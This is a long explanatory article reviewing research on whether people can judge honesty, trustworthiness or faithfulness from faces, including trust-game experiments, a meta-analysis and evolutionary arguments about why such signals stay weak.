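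The Spanish study did not reproduce the original result. How dishonest a student looked to 24 observers correlated at only .06 with the number of deceptions the student had accepted, and at .08 or less with three other versions of the score. But with 85 students, the confidence interval around .06 runs from about −.16 to .27. The original effect, which Rule and colleagues put at a d of 0.42, corresponds to a correlation of about .20. That falls within the interval, so the replication weakens the 1994 finding but does not refute it.

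Masip and Garrido also asked the students how truthful their family or flatmates considered them. These answers correlated with the four scores at .22 to .31, well above any correlation for the observers' judgments of the photographs. The students may have biased these secondhand reports, but their ratings of their own truthfulness did not significantly predict the scores. People who know someone may judge that person's truthfulness better than strangers who see only a photograph.

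### Unfaithful men

Gillian Rhodes, Leigh Simmons and Grace Morley of the University of Western Australia studied judgments of sexual faithfulness. They used photographs of 101 men and 88 women, all white, who had reported how often they had cheated on a partner or had sex with someone else's partner. According to the university's *Been cheating?* (2012), these reports came from an anonymous questionnaire, and participants saw each face for three seconds. The 68 participants, all students, rated how likely people of the opposite sex were to be unfaithful.

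Women's ratings of the men had some validity, but men's ratings of the women had none. One of the researchers reports in The Conversation's *Women may have the edge on men at detecting unfaithfulness* that women rated unfaithful men as faithful 38 percent of the time, while men rated unfaithful women as faithful 77 percent of the time. These error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often participants rated faithful people as unfaithful, because someone who rated everyone as unfaithful would never make this error.

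Foo, Loncarevic and colleagues (2019), in *Sexual unfaithfulness can be judged with some accuracy*, had 1,516 new raters judge the same 189 faces. The average ratings explained between 4 and 8 percent of the variation in men's reported behavior and none of the variation in women's. This time men could also judge other men. Between 12 and 18 percent of individual raters were significantly accurate about men's faces. For women's faces the figure was 1 to 4 percent, about what chance would produce.

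Picture choice can't explain this result, because all the photographs were frontal portraits with neutral expressions, and a mask covered most of the hair. Demographics probably can't explain it either. Older men have had more years to cheat, and the models that predicted cheating did not include age, but raters did not see older men as significantly more unfaithful.

A more serious concern is that the men reported their own cheating. Men with more masculine-looking faces were rated as more likely to cheat and also reported more cheating. Once Foo and colleagues took masculinity into account, the ratings no longer significantly predicted reported cheating. Masculine-looking men may cheat more, but they may also be readier to admit it or to exaggerate. Anonymity gives men less reason to hide affairs but doesn't stop them from inventing them. The men reported cheating with 1.4 people on average,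 with a standard deviation of 3.9, so a few men with high numbers could have had a large influence on the results.

As in the trust games, adding raters does not make up for having few faces. *Impressions of sexual unfaithfulness and their accuracy show a degree of universality* extended the test to East Asian women as raters, but the men they judged were white and came from the same collection. In Leivers, Simmons and Rhodes (2015), *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth*, men again failed to rate women's faithfulness accurately. They did better than chance only when choosing between a woman who had reported affairs and one who had not, and there were just 17 such pairs. In all these studies, the evidence about men's faces comes from the same collection of 101 men.

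Even if the link is real, it is weak evidence about trustworthiness impressions. In the original study, a separate group rated how trustworthy the same people looked, and these ratings were unrelated to reported sexual behavior. In Foo and colleagues' data, too, how untrustworthy a man looked did not significantly predict cheating or poaching after controlling for masculinity and attractiveness. Raters judged more attractive men to be more unfaithful, but those men had reported less poaching, so attractiveness was a misleading cue.

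### Nice children

The strongest evidence that facial impressions have some accuracy may come from a study of children, *Adults' facial impressions of children's niceness, but not shyness, show modest accuracy* (Collova, Sutherland and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked the parents of 86 children aged 4 to 11 for five recent photographs of each child, and 47 adults rated how nice the children looked. To measure how nice the children were, the researchers used a standard questionnaire that asks parents, for example, whether their child is considerate of other people's feelings, or often lies or cheats.

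Ratings of a single picture correlated with the parents' answers at about .27, on average over the five sets of pictures. Ratings averaged over all five pictures of a child correlated at .37, with a confidence interval from about .17 to .54. The increase is close to what the model above predicts, because averaging five pictures removes most of the variation specific to any one of them. In this study, as in Todorov and Porter's, ratings varied about as much between pictures of one child as between children. About half of the adults were individually accurate to a statistically significant degree. The adults' impressions of shyness did not match the parents' answers at all.

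Parents supplied both the pictures and the questionnaire answers about their children, which is an obvious weakness. A parent with a very favourable view of a child may give more positive answers and also send nicer-looking pictures. To reduce this problem, Collova and colleagues did not tell parents what the pictures were for, and most parents had filled in the questionnaire months before. The researchers also reasoned that a proud parent's choice should affect the nicest-looking picture most, so they repeated the analysis with only that picture of each child and then with only the least nice-looking one. The link held in both analyses.

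That check would miss a parent who sent five cheerful pictures, since even the least nice-looking one would be cheerful. However, earlier research found that parents and teachers give similar answers to this questionnaire, which suggests that the parents were not simply flattering their children. The link also remained after the researchers controlled for the child's sex. A more innocent explanation is that considerate children smile more often, and that five snapshots are enough to show it. In that case the adults would be responding to a habit of expression, which a single neutral portrait would mostly miss.

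Collova and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Li and colleagues, in which adults' impressions of how trustworthy children looked predicted the children's trustworthiness a year later. The study used one standardized picture of each of about 100 children, so the parents' choice of photographs cannot explain the result. Studies of adults that also used one standardized picture per person had mixed results. Bond and colleagues found a link between impressions and willingness to deceive, and a 2010 study by Stirrat and Perrett found one with cooperation in an economic game, but the study of students tempted to cheat on a test found no link.

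## How strong the link is and how confident people are

None of the trust-game and cheating experiments used enough faces to measure a weak link well. A meta-analysis can measure one better by pooling the results of many studies. Foo and colleagues published one in 2022, using some data that the original researchers sent them. They found that people judge trustworthiness from faces slightly better than chance, and concluded that this accuracy is "unlikely to be of practical utility".

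The average correlation between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were was .14 across faces. The average effect across perceivers was .27. The two numbers are on different scales, so .27 is not necessarily the better result.

The .14 is an ordinary correlation between the faces' average ratings and what the people did. The .27 starts from how well each perceiver judged a set of faces. The usual way to turn such scores into an r is to divide their average margin over chance by their standard deviation, which gives d, and then calculate

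r = d / √(1 + d²).

An r of this kind rises with the number of faces each perceiver judges, even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose that everyone is right 52 percent of the time in the long run, where chance is 50, and that scores differ only through luck. With 20 faces, the scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so d is 2/11 and r is about .18. With 100 faces, the standard deviation is 5 points and r is about .37. An r of .27 could come from people who are right 53 percent of the time on short tests or 51 percent of the time on long ones.

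An effect found across perceivers may also disappear with other faces, a weakness already noted in the successful trust-game studies. The .14 figure is therefore a better guide to how much people can learn from a new face.

The effect across perceivers was stronger for judgments of aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for judgments of agreeableness, criminality, honesty and financial reciprocity, which is what trust games measure. The .27 therefore probably overstates how well perceivers judge honesty and repayment, which matter most to employers and lenders.

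The result for unfaithfulness is also less secure than it looks, partly because so much of it rests on one collection of photographs. When Leivers and colleagues asked men to choose the more faithful of two women, the men did best on pairs in which the faithful woman also looked more trustworthy (a correlation of .72 across the 17 pairs). The men seem to have picked whichever woman looked more trustworthy, and more often than not she was the faithful one.

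Foo and colleagues also mapped the literature and found that most studies came from Western countries, that research groups paid little attention to one another's work, and that reports were often unclear. A meta-analysis cannot remove flaws that its studies share. If researchers compared mug shots with flattering portraits, the average will be too high. Crude measures of behavior make it too low. If they captured general trustworthiness as loosely as in the earlier example (a correlation of .5), the .14 correlation would reflect a true correlation of .28.

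### What a correlation of .14 amounts to

Squaring the correlation of .14 gives .0196, so the average trustworthiness rating of a face accounts for about 2 percent of the variance in behavior.

The figure is easier to grasp with two people. If looks and behavior both follow a bell curve, the chance that the more trustworthy-looking person is also the more trustworthy one is

1/2 + arcsin(.14)/π = .545.

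Someone who relied on looks would be right about 54.5 times in 100, and someone who tossed a coin would be right 50 times.

Even the .14 correlation assumes ratings averaged over many people. Under the earlier conversion from panels to single raters, one parent's ratings of babysitters would correlate with behavior at only about .14 × √.20, or .06. The parent would pick the more trustworthy of two candidates about 52 times in 100.

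In the Zurich trust game, trustees returned 6.78 francs on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. With a correlation of .14, a trustee who looked one standard deviation more trustworthy than average would return about 1 franc more. The sender gains only if the trustee returns more than 10 francs, which is 3.2 above the average. For the expected return to reach 10 francs, the trustee would have to look about 3.3 standard deviations more trustworthy than average, as roughly one person in 2,000 does.

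A weak signal can still be useful to an organization that makes many decisions, just as a casino profits from a small edge, but only if the organization has no better information.

### Why beating chance is a low bar

In their 2015 review, Todorov and colleagues call above-chance accuracy "a rather feeble benchmark". They argue that researchers should compare facial impressions with other information people usually have, such as how common a characteristic is.

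The first study in Olivola and Todorov's *Fooled by First Impressions?* (2010) used more than a million guesses about strangers' characteristics, which people made from photographs on a popular website. These guesses were generally less accurate than guesses based only on base rates, meaning how common each characteristic is. The gap was largest for characteristics with very unequal base rates, such as sexual orientation and drug use. It disappeared or reversed only when the categories were about equally common.

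In their second study, over a thousand participants saw photographs of American politicians one at a time and guessed whether each was a Republican or a Democrat. The experimenters varied the base rate, the proportion of Republicans, from 10 to 90 percent in steps of 10 and told half of the participants what it was. People who knew that 90 percent of the politicians belonged to one party could have been right 90 percent of the time by always naming that party, but they fell far short of that. Participants beat the base rate only when the parties were equally common, which rarely happens outside a laboratory.

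When most people repay trust, judging them by a weak cue such as the face can be less accurate than ignoring the cue. If 80 of 100 trustees repay, predicting that all of them will is correct 80 times. Someone who looks at their faces and correctly judges 55 percent of those who repay and 55 percent of those who don't is correct only 55 times.

A more careful perceiver would also use the base rate and call only the 20 least trustworthy-looking people cheats. Choosing 20 people at random would catch 4 of the 20 real cheats on average, while choosing by face, with a correlation of .14, would catch about 5. The perceiver would wrongly accuse 15 reliable people, trust the other 15 cheats and judge 70 of the 100 people correctly. At this correlation, someone would have to look about six standard deviations less trustworthy than average to be more likely than not to cheat, and practically nobody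 does.

But the type of error matters too. Someone who judges everyone reliable will never identify a cheat, and a parent may prefer turning away several good babysitters to hiring a bad one. Knowing the base rate also doesn't help anyone choose between two candidates from the same group. Judging their faces might work slightly better than tossing a coin, but calling a previous employer would probably help more.

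People were 56 percent accurate at telling which of two rival candidates was the Republican, but their accuracy fell to chance when the candidates were similar in age, sex and ethnicity. To test how well these characteristics alone predict party, the researchers simulated simple rules that check one at a time. For instance, a rule might pick the man if only one candidate is a man, and move on to the next characteristic if there is no clear difference. If the candidates matched on all three, the rule guessed at random.

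Todorov and colleagues report that every one of these rules vastly outperformed the human participants, even though people looking at the photographs could see age, sex and ethnicity as well as everything else in the face. People gave too little weight to the obvious differences and too much to subtle ones. They might have done better if they had seen only a list of the three facts.

### The dispute over the kernel of truth

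Olivola, Funk and Todorov (2014) described how people with certain facial features are more likely to win elections or avoid conviction, a bias they called "face-ism" and wanted society to fight. In *Face-ism and kernels of truth in facial inferences*, Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and de Neys (2015) called the argument powerful but defended the idea that the impressions contain some truth. Todorov, Funk and Olivola (2015) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Response to Bonnefon et al. Limited 'kernels of truth' in facial inferences*.

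As the titles suggest, the disagreement is narrow. The French team accepts that accuracy is quite limited and that trusting faces can do social harm, but considers even a small amount of accuracy important for theory, because if faces carry any information about honesty, that needs explaining. Todorov and his co-authors are more concerned with practice. They see no reason to consult a face, since judgments from faces are less accurate than guesses from base rates, and what accuracy they have may come partly from selected photographs and demographic differences.

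Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz asked researchers to apply the same standards to evidence of prejudice and evidence of accuracy, and warned against giving more weight to evidence of prejudice when both are scant. They made this argument in *Trustworthiness perception at zero acquaintance* (2017), a commentary on a book by the psychologist Lee Jussim.

Small samples of faces seem to be a problem both for the studies that found a link and for those that didn't. To detect a correlation of .14 four times in five, a study needs about 400 faces. The cheating study and the Zurich and Münster games each had fewer than 80, so their null results do not contradict the meta-analysis.

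The theoretical question is therefore still open. Even if Bonnefon and colleagues are right that these impressions contain a kernel of truth, a correlation of .14 is of little practical use. Other researchers also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Sutherland and Young cite the meta-analysis as a reason that using these impressions in everyday life is problematic, while Siddique and colleagues cite it to suggest that fast impressions may be worth their errors if they contain a little truth. Clare Sutherland is an author of both papers and of the meta-analysis.

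### Knowing when an impression is right

Low average accuracy would matter less if people knew which of their impressions to trust. Suppose one face in ten shows for certain whether a babysitter is trustworthy, and a parent has a 50 percent chance of guessing right about the rest. The parent would be right about 55 percent of babysitters (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55). A parent who could recognize the revealing faces could avoid mistakes by acting only on those, but one who felt equally sure about every face and acted on every impression would be wrong 45 percent of the time.

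When judging faces, people seem to have almost no meta-accuracy, the ability to tell which of their judgments are likely to be right. Todorov and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which participants tried to tell business executives, generals, politicians and sports coaches apart by their faces. Participants could not tell which of their guesses were more likely to be right, and those who were more confident overall were no more accurate. The results were much the same for guesses about politicians' parties.

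The most thorough test is *Testing perceivers’ accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces* (Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024). It covered general personality rather than honesty, and used photographs of German students who had neutral expressions and had filled in a personality questionnaire. In the first study, 223 Dutch students each rated 20 of 140 women on five traits and said how confident they were in each rating. The rater with the most accurate ratings and the rater whose confidence best matched their accuracy each won a 50-euro voucher.

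The ratings were not accurate. Each face's average rating correlated with the woman's own answers at between −.08 and .09, depending on the trait. The lowest correlation was for extraversion, for which the study of cheating students had found .30, and the highest was for conscientiousness, which covers being dependable. With 140 faces, a correlation of .09 is still compatible with a true correlation of .14.

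The students' confidence averaged 6.3 on a nine-point scale. A student's more confident ratings were no more accurate than the same student's less confident ones, and the more confident students were no better judges than the others (the correlation between confidence and accuracy was −.02).

In the second study, 423 Americans each saw 90 pairs of faces and chose the more extraverted person in each pair. Earlier studies had found extraversion the easiest trait to read from a face. For every pair, participants received 10 coins, which they could keep or bet on their answer. A correct bet doubled the coins and a wrong one lost them. The participant who collected the most coins received a $25 bonus, which gave participants a reason to bet only when their answer was likely to be right.

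Participants chose correctly 51.1 percent of the time. This was just significantly above chance (p = .049), but the Bayes factor was about 28 to 1 in favor of pure chance. By the formula given earlier, 51.1 percent on a test with 90 pairs corresponds to an effect across perceivers of about .2, which sounds much more impressive. Pairs who differed more in extraversion were no easier to judge, although they should have been if extraversion showed in the face.

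Participants were no more accurate when they bet than when they kept their coins. They finished with an average of 912.6 coins, slightly more than the 900 expected by chance, but being right 51.1 percent of the time accounts for nearly all of the difference. Someone with that accuracy gains 0.22 coins per bet on average, whichever pairs they bet on. The participants whose bets the researchers analyzed placed about 49 each, so they would have gained about 11 coins without knowing when they were right.

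At the end of the experiment, the experimenters reminded participants that guessing would get about half the pairs right, then asked how many they had judged correctly. The average estimate was 63 percent. About 84 percent of participants overestimated their accuracy and 14 percent underestimated it. Participants who gave higher estimates were no more accurate (the correlation was −.06).

People can become more confident in their judgment of a face without becoming more accurate, as they did when Willis and Todorov gave them more time to look. Someone who feels sure about a candidate may sound more convincing to a colleague on a hiring panel, even though that certainty is not evidence about the candidate.

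### Who believes that faces reveal character

Many people believe that a face shows what its owner is like. In surveys that Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues cite, 69 percent of American and 47 percent of Japanese respondents said they could tell how kind someone was from their face.

In *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*, Jaeger, Evans and colleagues (2025) surveyed four samples from three countries about the belief that faces reveal personality. Participants imagined a stranger's passport photograph and rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with three statements, such as that they could learn something about someone's personality just from looking at their face. The researchers counted everyone who scored above the midpoint as a believer.

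| Sample | Participants | Believers (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults (representative sample) | 2,624 | 52.1 |
| British adults recruited online | 229 | 47.6 |
| Nigerian adults recruited online | 147 | 43.5 |
| Dutch psychology students | 388 | 55.2 |

Many of these believers were only mildly convinced, since the averages were all close to the midpoint of 4. In the large Dutch sample, belief did not vary significantly with income or education. Belief was very slightly stronger among women and younger people.

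People who believed in physiognomy tended to trust their intuition in general. Participants rated statements such as "I trust my initial feelings about people", and their scores correlated with belief in physiognomy at .41 in the British sample, .35 in the Nigerian sample and .41 among the Dutch students. Two of the statements were about first impressions or judging character by appearance, which inflated the correlations. Without those two, the correlations were between .30 and .35.

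The British participants also took a test of whether they would override a tempting wrong answer. One question asks what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place (second, though many people say first). Scores were unrelated to belief in physiognomy. Believers put more trust in their feelings, but they don't seem to be worse at checking their first thoughts, at least on puzzles of this kind.

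The Dutch students also rated the trustworthiness of 20 people with neutral expressions, and after each rating said how confident they were that it was accurate. Students with more faith in their intuition were more confident in their ratings (a correlation of .26), and so were those who believed more strongly in physiognomy (.29). Both links are modest, each accounting for less than a tenth of the differences in confidence. Because the researchers had no record of how the 20 people behaved, they could not test whether the confident students were right. They also could not tell whether trusting one's intuition leads to a belief in face reading, or whether people who feel they read faces well come to trust their intuition more.

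## Why a face says so little about honesty

Recognizing honest strangers is useful, so people would trust anyone with a facial feature that reliably indicated honesty. Dishonest people who had the feature would benefit from that trust and have more children, until the feature no longer indicated honesty. This is a theoretical reason to expect a correlation as small as the .14 in the meta-analysis.

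### How a reliable marker would lose its meaning

Suppose that in the Zurich trust game everyone with a cleft chin returns 15 francs and everyone else keeps all 30. Trustors notice this and send money only to people with cleft chins. Trustees with the chin then end each round with 27 francs, while the others end with their original 12. Honest people earn more because the chin identifies them as honest.

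Suppose trustors send money to people with cleft chins. If chin shape and honesty have separate causes, a dishonest person can also be born with a cleft chin. Trustors send this person money too, and the person keeps it, ending each round with 42 francs, while an honest person with the same chin ends with 27. If people have descendants in proportion to what they earn, dishonest people with cleft chins multiply 42/27, or about 1.56, times as fast as honest people with cleft chins.

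With the same payoffs, trustors gain on average from sending money only while fewer than a third of the recipients are cheats. If 1 percent of people with cleft chins are cheats at the start, that share rises to 26 percent after eight generations and 35 percent after nine. Trustors then lose money on average by trusting people with cleft chins, so they have no reason to look at chins.

Imitation can spread a marker of trustworthiness to dishonest people faster than inheritance can. If the marker were a haircut, for example, they could copy it. Jaeger and colleagues mention the objection to facial markers in general that imitators could look trustworthy and benefit from trust without repaying it.

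Biologists call a marker of this kind a green beard, after an imaginary gene that gives people a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one. A mutant with the beard but without the kindness makes the beard an unreliable sign of kindness. Biologists have found only a few possible examples in nature, among ants, amoebas and yeast.

A marker of dishonesty would fail in the same way, because people would avoid cheats who had it, and cheats without it would prosper.

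A weak link between a facial feature and honesty is consistent with this argument, because cheats gain little from a feature that barely affects trust. But people do act on faces, as the altered photographs in Zurich showed, so a strong and lasting link between a fixed feature and honesty would be hard to explain.

### What could keep a signal honest

A signal can stay honest if it costs cheats enough more than it costs honest people. In the example, winning trust is worth 15 francs to an honest trustee (27 instead of 12) and 30 francs to a cheat (42 instead of 12). If anyone could buy a cleft chin at the same price, cheats would buy one whenever honest people would, because they gain twice as much from it. The price would separate the two only if it were under 15 francs for honest people and over 30 for cheats. It is hard to see why a cleft chin would cost a cheat more.

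Punishment can also deter false signals, if people remember who cheated them and warn others. But that protection depends on knowing a person's reputation, which a stranger's photograph doesn't show.

A signal will also stay reliable if nobody can fake it, because whatever makes a person behave honestly produces the signal too. The economist Robert Frank built a theory of the emotions on this idea. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) starts with blushing. A blush may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but people known to blush have a great advantage when others must decide whether to trust them.

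Frank developed the theory in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarizes the theory's main proposal, which is that emotions commit people to actions that cold calculation would reject. Guilt can stop someone from cheating even when cheating would benefit them. Anger can make someone punish a cheat even when doing so brings the punisher more harm than benefit.

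A conscience helps people find partners only if others can tell that they have one. Frank argued that others often can, because feelings show in the face, voice and posture, and these displays are hard to produce at will. For example, the muscle around the eye contracts in many genuine smiles and is hard to contract deliberately.

Cheats who look trustworthy could not easily evolve if sympathy produces both kind behavior and a sympathetic expression, because a mutation that removed the sympathy would remove the expression too. This argument depends on a single mechanism producing both. If separate parts of the brain control the expression and the behavior, natural selection could keep the sympathetic expression and drop the kind behavior.

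Frank expected a population to settle into a mixture of honest people and cheats. Watching others closely takes effort, and if nearly everyone were honest, few would bother. The remaining cheats would then do well until watching people was worth the effort again.

*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory has to rely on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that rational people would adopt a disposition to keep bargains even when they would gain by breaking them. Other philosophers have severely criticized this idea, and the article examines how much of Frank's theory can be defended without it.

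Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat emotional displays as commitments. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, participants decided how much money to offer another person, who had threatened to refuse anything below a stated share. When the person demanded 70 percent, a threat that is not very believable, participants offered more if a film clip showed an angry face instead of a neutral one. When the person demanded an even split, the expression made no difference. Anger therefore made a doubtful threat more convincing, but the experiment did not test whether angry people carry out their threats.

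Even if Frank is right, his theory applies to displays of feeling, not to features like the distance between a person's eyes. A photograph with a neutral expression leaves out most of what he thinks people can read. This fits the Belgian experiment, in which people judging photographs did better with those taken at the moment of decision than with neutral ones.

### Wide faces

Researchers have proposed fixed markers anyway. The best known is the facial width-to-height ratio, the distance between the cheekbones divided by the distance from the upper lip to the brow. Several studies, including the 2010 study by Stirrat and Perrett, reported that men with relatively wide faces were more aggressive, more prone to unethical behavior and less trustworthy in economic games.

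People do respond to the width of a face. In four studies reported in *The Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Shares Stronger Links With Judgments of Aggression*, Geniole, Molnar and colleagues (2014) found that a man's facial width-to-height ratio was more closely related to how aggressive he looked than to how trustworthy he looked. They hypothesized that observers distrust wide-faced men because they think such men look aggressive.

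The ratio has been a poor predictor of behavior. The 2013 study in which raters guessed how men had played a game much like the trust game also measured the men's faces. Of the 54 men, 41 had received money from a partner and so had a chance to exploit someone. Their facial width was not significantly related to how much they returned (p = .47). If anything, wider-faced men returned slightly more, the opposite of what was expected.

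The 28 raters still tended to guess that wider-faced men had returned less, though this was only marginally significant (p = .07). They also guessed that attractive men had returned more, but those men returned no more than the others.

A study of only 41 men has a good chance of detecting a correlation of about .4 but not a much smaller one. In 2017 Michal Kosinski ran a far larger test, comparing the facial width-to-height ratio of 137,163 people with 55 questionnaire measures, including impulsiveness and a sense of fairness. He found no substantial link with any of them. People may describe themselves too kindly in questionnaires, so the result does not settle how they behave when money is at stake. But if wide-faced men differed much in character from other men, a sample that large should have shown some trace of it.

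Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) tested whether still images reveal how people play a prisoner's dilemma, and the title of their paper calls the role of facial cues "limited and nuanced".

### Growing into a face

Looks and honesty could also become linked without any biological connection. Averaged over many people, impressions of a face are quite stable, so shop assistants, teachers and employers will be a little more suspicious of someone with a dishonest-looking face for decades. That person may decide there is no point in being honest, while someone whom strangers have always trusted may want to deserve that trust. The impression would then be self-fulfilling, becoming slightly accurate by adulthood even though it had no basis at first.

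Slepian and Ames (2016), in *Internalized Impressions*, looked for this effect among 90 M.B.A. students from one course. The students played a game in pairs. Each player privately drew a card marked high or low and decided whether to tell the truth about it. The two announced their claims and spent two or three minutes face to face, trying to persuade each other. Then each privately decided whether to believe the other.

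A player earned 10 points for telling a truth that the other player believed, 20 for a lie the other believed, and nothing for a claim the other didn't believe. Players also gained 10 points for believing a truth and lost 20 for believing a lie. Lying therefore earned at least as many points as honesty unless it made a player less convincing. The best players won gift cards worth $25 or $50. Each student played ten rounds with different classmates, and in the 900 resulting choices between lying and telling the truth, students told the truth 62 percent of the time.

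Two days before the game, the researchers photographed the students with neutral expressions during a class exercise. The students didn't yet know about the game, so none of them could have been planning to lie in it. Thirty online judges then rated how trustworthy each face looked.

Students who looked more trustworthy told the truth more often. The correlation was .22, and each extra point on the seven-point rating scale was associated with about 12 more truthful choices per 100.

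Just before playing, the students had also predicted how often they would tell the truth and how often others would believe them. Students who looked more trustworthy expected to be believed more often (a correlation of .26). Those who expected to be believed more often planned to be more honest (.38), and those who planned to be more honest generally were (.72). Slepian and Ames concluded that people absorb the expectations others form from their faces and act accordingly.

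This chain of expectations explains only part of the result. If looks affected honesty only through these steps, the correlation between the two should be about .26 × .38 × .72, or .07, a third of the observed .22. The paper's regression estimates are similar: the path through expectations accounts for 0.036 of a total effect of 0.124, or about 30 percent. Something else would have to explain the rest, and with 90 people, much of it could be chance.

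The correlation between looking trustworthy and being honest was .22 among 90 people. It was only just significant (p = .041), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about .01 to .41. The researchers also tested whether attractiveness, a babyish face, a happy or angry look and the student's sex predicted honesty. A babyish face predicted it (p = .026) slightly more reliably than a trustworthy one did.

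The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The students made both predictions after hearing the rules, and someone who already planned to lie may have expected to be believed less for that reason. They were also classmates, so a student with a reputation for bluffing might have expected suspicion regardless of their face. Slepian and Ames suggest a better test for a future study, in which experimenters would change how much trust people expect and see whether their honesty changes too.

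Looking honest could also make someone less honest, if they discover that others believe their lies and so lie more. In this game, students who expected others to believe them were somewhat more honest (a correlation of .21), the opposite of what one would expect if they were exploiting their looks. But the prizes were small, and the liars had to face classmates they would see again.

The argument about the cleft chin applies only partly to self-fulfilling impressions. The link between face and honesty would form anew in each person's life, so it would not need to survive many generations of cheats. But people who look trustworthy would still be tempted to lie. A successful lie paid twice as much as a successful truth, and classmates believed the trustworthy-looking students more often, even after several minutes of conversation.

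### Faces in motion

Frank's theory predicts that people should learn more from watching someone than from a photograph. Krumhuber, Manstead and colleagues (2007) showed in *Facial Dynamics as Indicators of Trustworthiness and Cooperative Behavior* that movement affects whom people trust. They took film of three women and animated only the area around the mouth, so that the same woman could smile in different ways. The "authentic" smile took 0.8 seconds to form and about 2 seconds to fade. The "fake" one took about 0.4 seconds to form, stayed at full strength for about 4 seconds, and took about 0.4 seconds to fade.

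Ninety students each saw one woman with an authentic smile, a fake smile or a neutral expression, then played a trust game with her for real money. A student could keep £1 or pass the turn to her. She could then take £1.25 and leave the student with 80 pence, or pass the turn back, which allowed both to finish with £1.20. Of the students who saw the authentic smile, 93 percent passed the turn, compared with 63 percent of those who saw the fake smile and 30 percent of those who saw no smile.

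The students were right to notice the timing of the smiles if earlier research is correct that posed smiles appear and fade faster than genuine ones. But the woman they thought they were playing with was a computer program that always passed the turn back, so the experiment shows what wins trust but can't show whether a person's smile indicates how trustworthy they are.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that emotional displays are hard to fake. Even the fake smile won more than twice as much trust as a neutral face, so a cheat would gain by using it. The "authentic" smile was artificial too, since the researchers made both smiles by rearranging film of the mouth.

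Watching a moving face did not help observers in the live-video game that Qi and He analyzed, where the other player's silent face was their only clue to whether a number was true. The 23 observers made about 11,000 judgments and got 49.8 percent right, almost exactly what guessing would produce. Their accuracy didn't improve over the 11 sessions, although they learned after every trial whether they had been right.

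### Talking before a decision

People predict behavior better after a conversation than from a face alone. In a 1993 experiment by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, groups of three strangers talked for half an hour and then played a prisoner's dilemma. They could promise to cooperate but were free to break the promise. Participants predicted each other's choices better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), who replicated the experiment, call the original a classic because the participants knew that the game was coming. Participants in many other studies of first impressions have little reason to deceive.

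In a conversation, a person may admit to planning to defect. That can't be the whole explanation, because a later experiment found similar accuracy even after its author left out people who had said they would defect. Promises also help, because many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to. If three people have agreed to cooperate and seem to believe one another, an onlooker can make a good guess about what the conditional cooperators among them will do, without judging anyone's character from their face.

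Fehr and Fischbacher argued against Frank in *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005). They accepted that people predict one another's choices better than chance, and attributed it to conditional cooperation. They also pointed out that selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. If so, the predictions were not accurate enough to protect honest people, and evolution would favor the selfish. Frank disputed their reading of the experiments in his reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005).

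Conversation can also change what people do. Kurzban's *The Social Psychophysics of Cooperation* describes a typical ten-round game in which players contribute to a shared pot. Contributions start at around 50 percent and fall towards zero. Players contribute more when they can talk face to face before deciding, and researchers still debate why. Some of the accuracy of predictions made after a conversation may therefore come from agreements reached during it.

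Gestures seem to add some information as well. In 2012 David DeSteno and colleagues had pairs of strangers talk for five minutes before playing a game in which they could share money or keep it. People who often touched their hands and faces, crossed their arms and leaned away tended to share less, but the four gestures were informative only in combination. People also trusted a robot less when it made these gestures in conversation than when it made other movements. Like the pictures from the Belgian game, though, the players' gestures came from people who were about to make a particular decision.

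### What people did last time

In an experiment at Chapman University in California, 94 students played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each chose either to split $10 with their partner or to try to take all of it, and if both tried to take it all, neither got anything. A camera filmed their faces as they decided. Then 422 people online guessed what each student had done, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. Some saw a silent clip of two or three seconds, some a still from the clip, some only the student's gender and some only an identification number.

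In the first round, 74.5 percent of the students chose to split. The online raters correctly identified 59.8 percent of the students who split and 44.8 percent of those who tried to take all, or about 56 percent overall. Someone who guessed "split" every time would have been right 74.5 percent of the time.

Raters who saw the clips were no more accurate than those who saw the stills, and neither group had a clear advantage over raters who knew only the student's gender. Knowing the gender helped because 86 percent of the women split, compared with 61 percent of the men. The raters expected women to split more often, but they underestimated how often both men and women would.

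The raters then learned what each student and partner had done in the first round and guessed about the second. Their accuracy rose in all four groups, including the one that had seen only identification numbers.

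## What people do with the impression

Someone's past behavior is better evidence than their face, but people who know both still let the face influence them. In experiments, people entrust much more money to a trustworthy-looking partner when they know nothing else about the partner, and slightly more when they know how the partner has behaved. Studies of loans, rentals and prison sentences also suggest that faces influence decisions, but they are harder to interpret.

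### Paying for a trustworthy face

Rezlescu and colleagues had 15 people play 40 rounds of a trust game, with 100 virtual pounds to invest in each. The partners were 20 computer-generated characters, each shown once in a trustworthy version and once in an untrustworthy one. The two versions were three standard deviations either side of the original face on the dimension from the 2008 model. On average, participants invested 42 percent more in the trustworthy versions (61.91 pounds) than in the untrustworthy ones (43.69 pounds).

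The virtual money for a whole round was worth only 10 pence, so participants may not have thought hard about it. In a later experiment, 20 other people had £5 to invest in each round, and the researchers paid out one round chosen at random. Each person saw only one version of each character, so nobody could compare the two. Participants still invested 40 percent more in characters with trustworthy-looking faces, £2.80 against £2.00. This fits the Zurich result, where altering the shape of a trustee's face changed how often people sent money.

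The researchers call these facial features "unfakeable". The faces had no hair, identical skin and neutral expressions, so only their shape could affect the investments, and people can't change the shape of their face without surgery. But on a scale from 1 (angry) to 7 (happy), people rated the trustworthy versions 5.9 on average and the untrustworthy ones 3.6. Participants may therefore have invested more partly because the trustworthy faces seemed to smile slightly, which people can fake.

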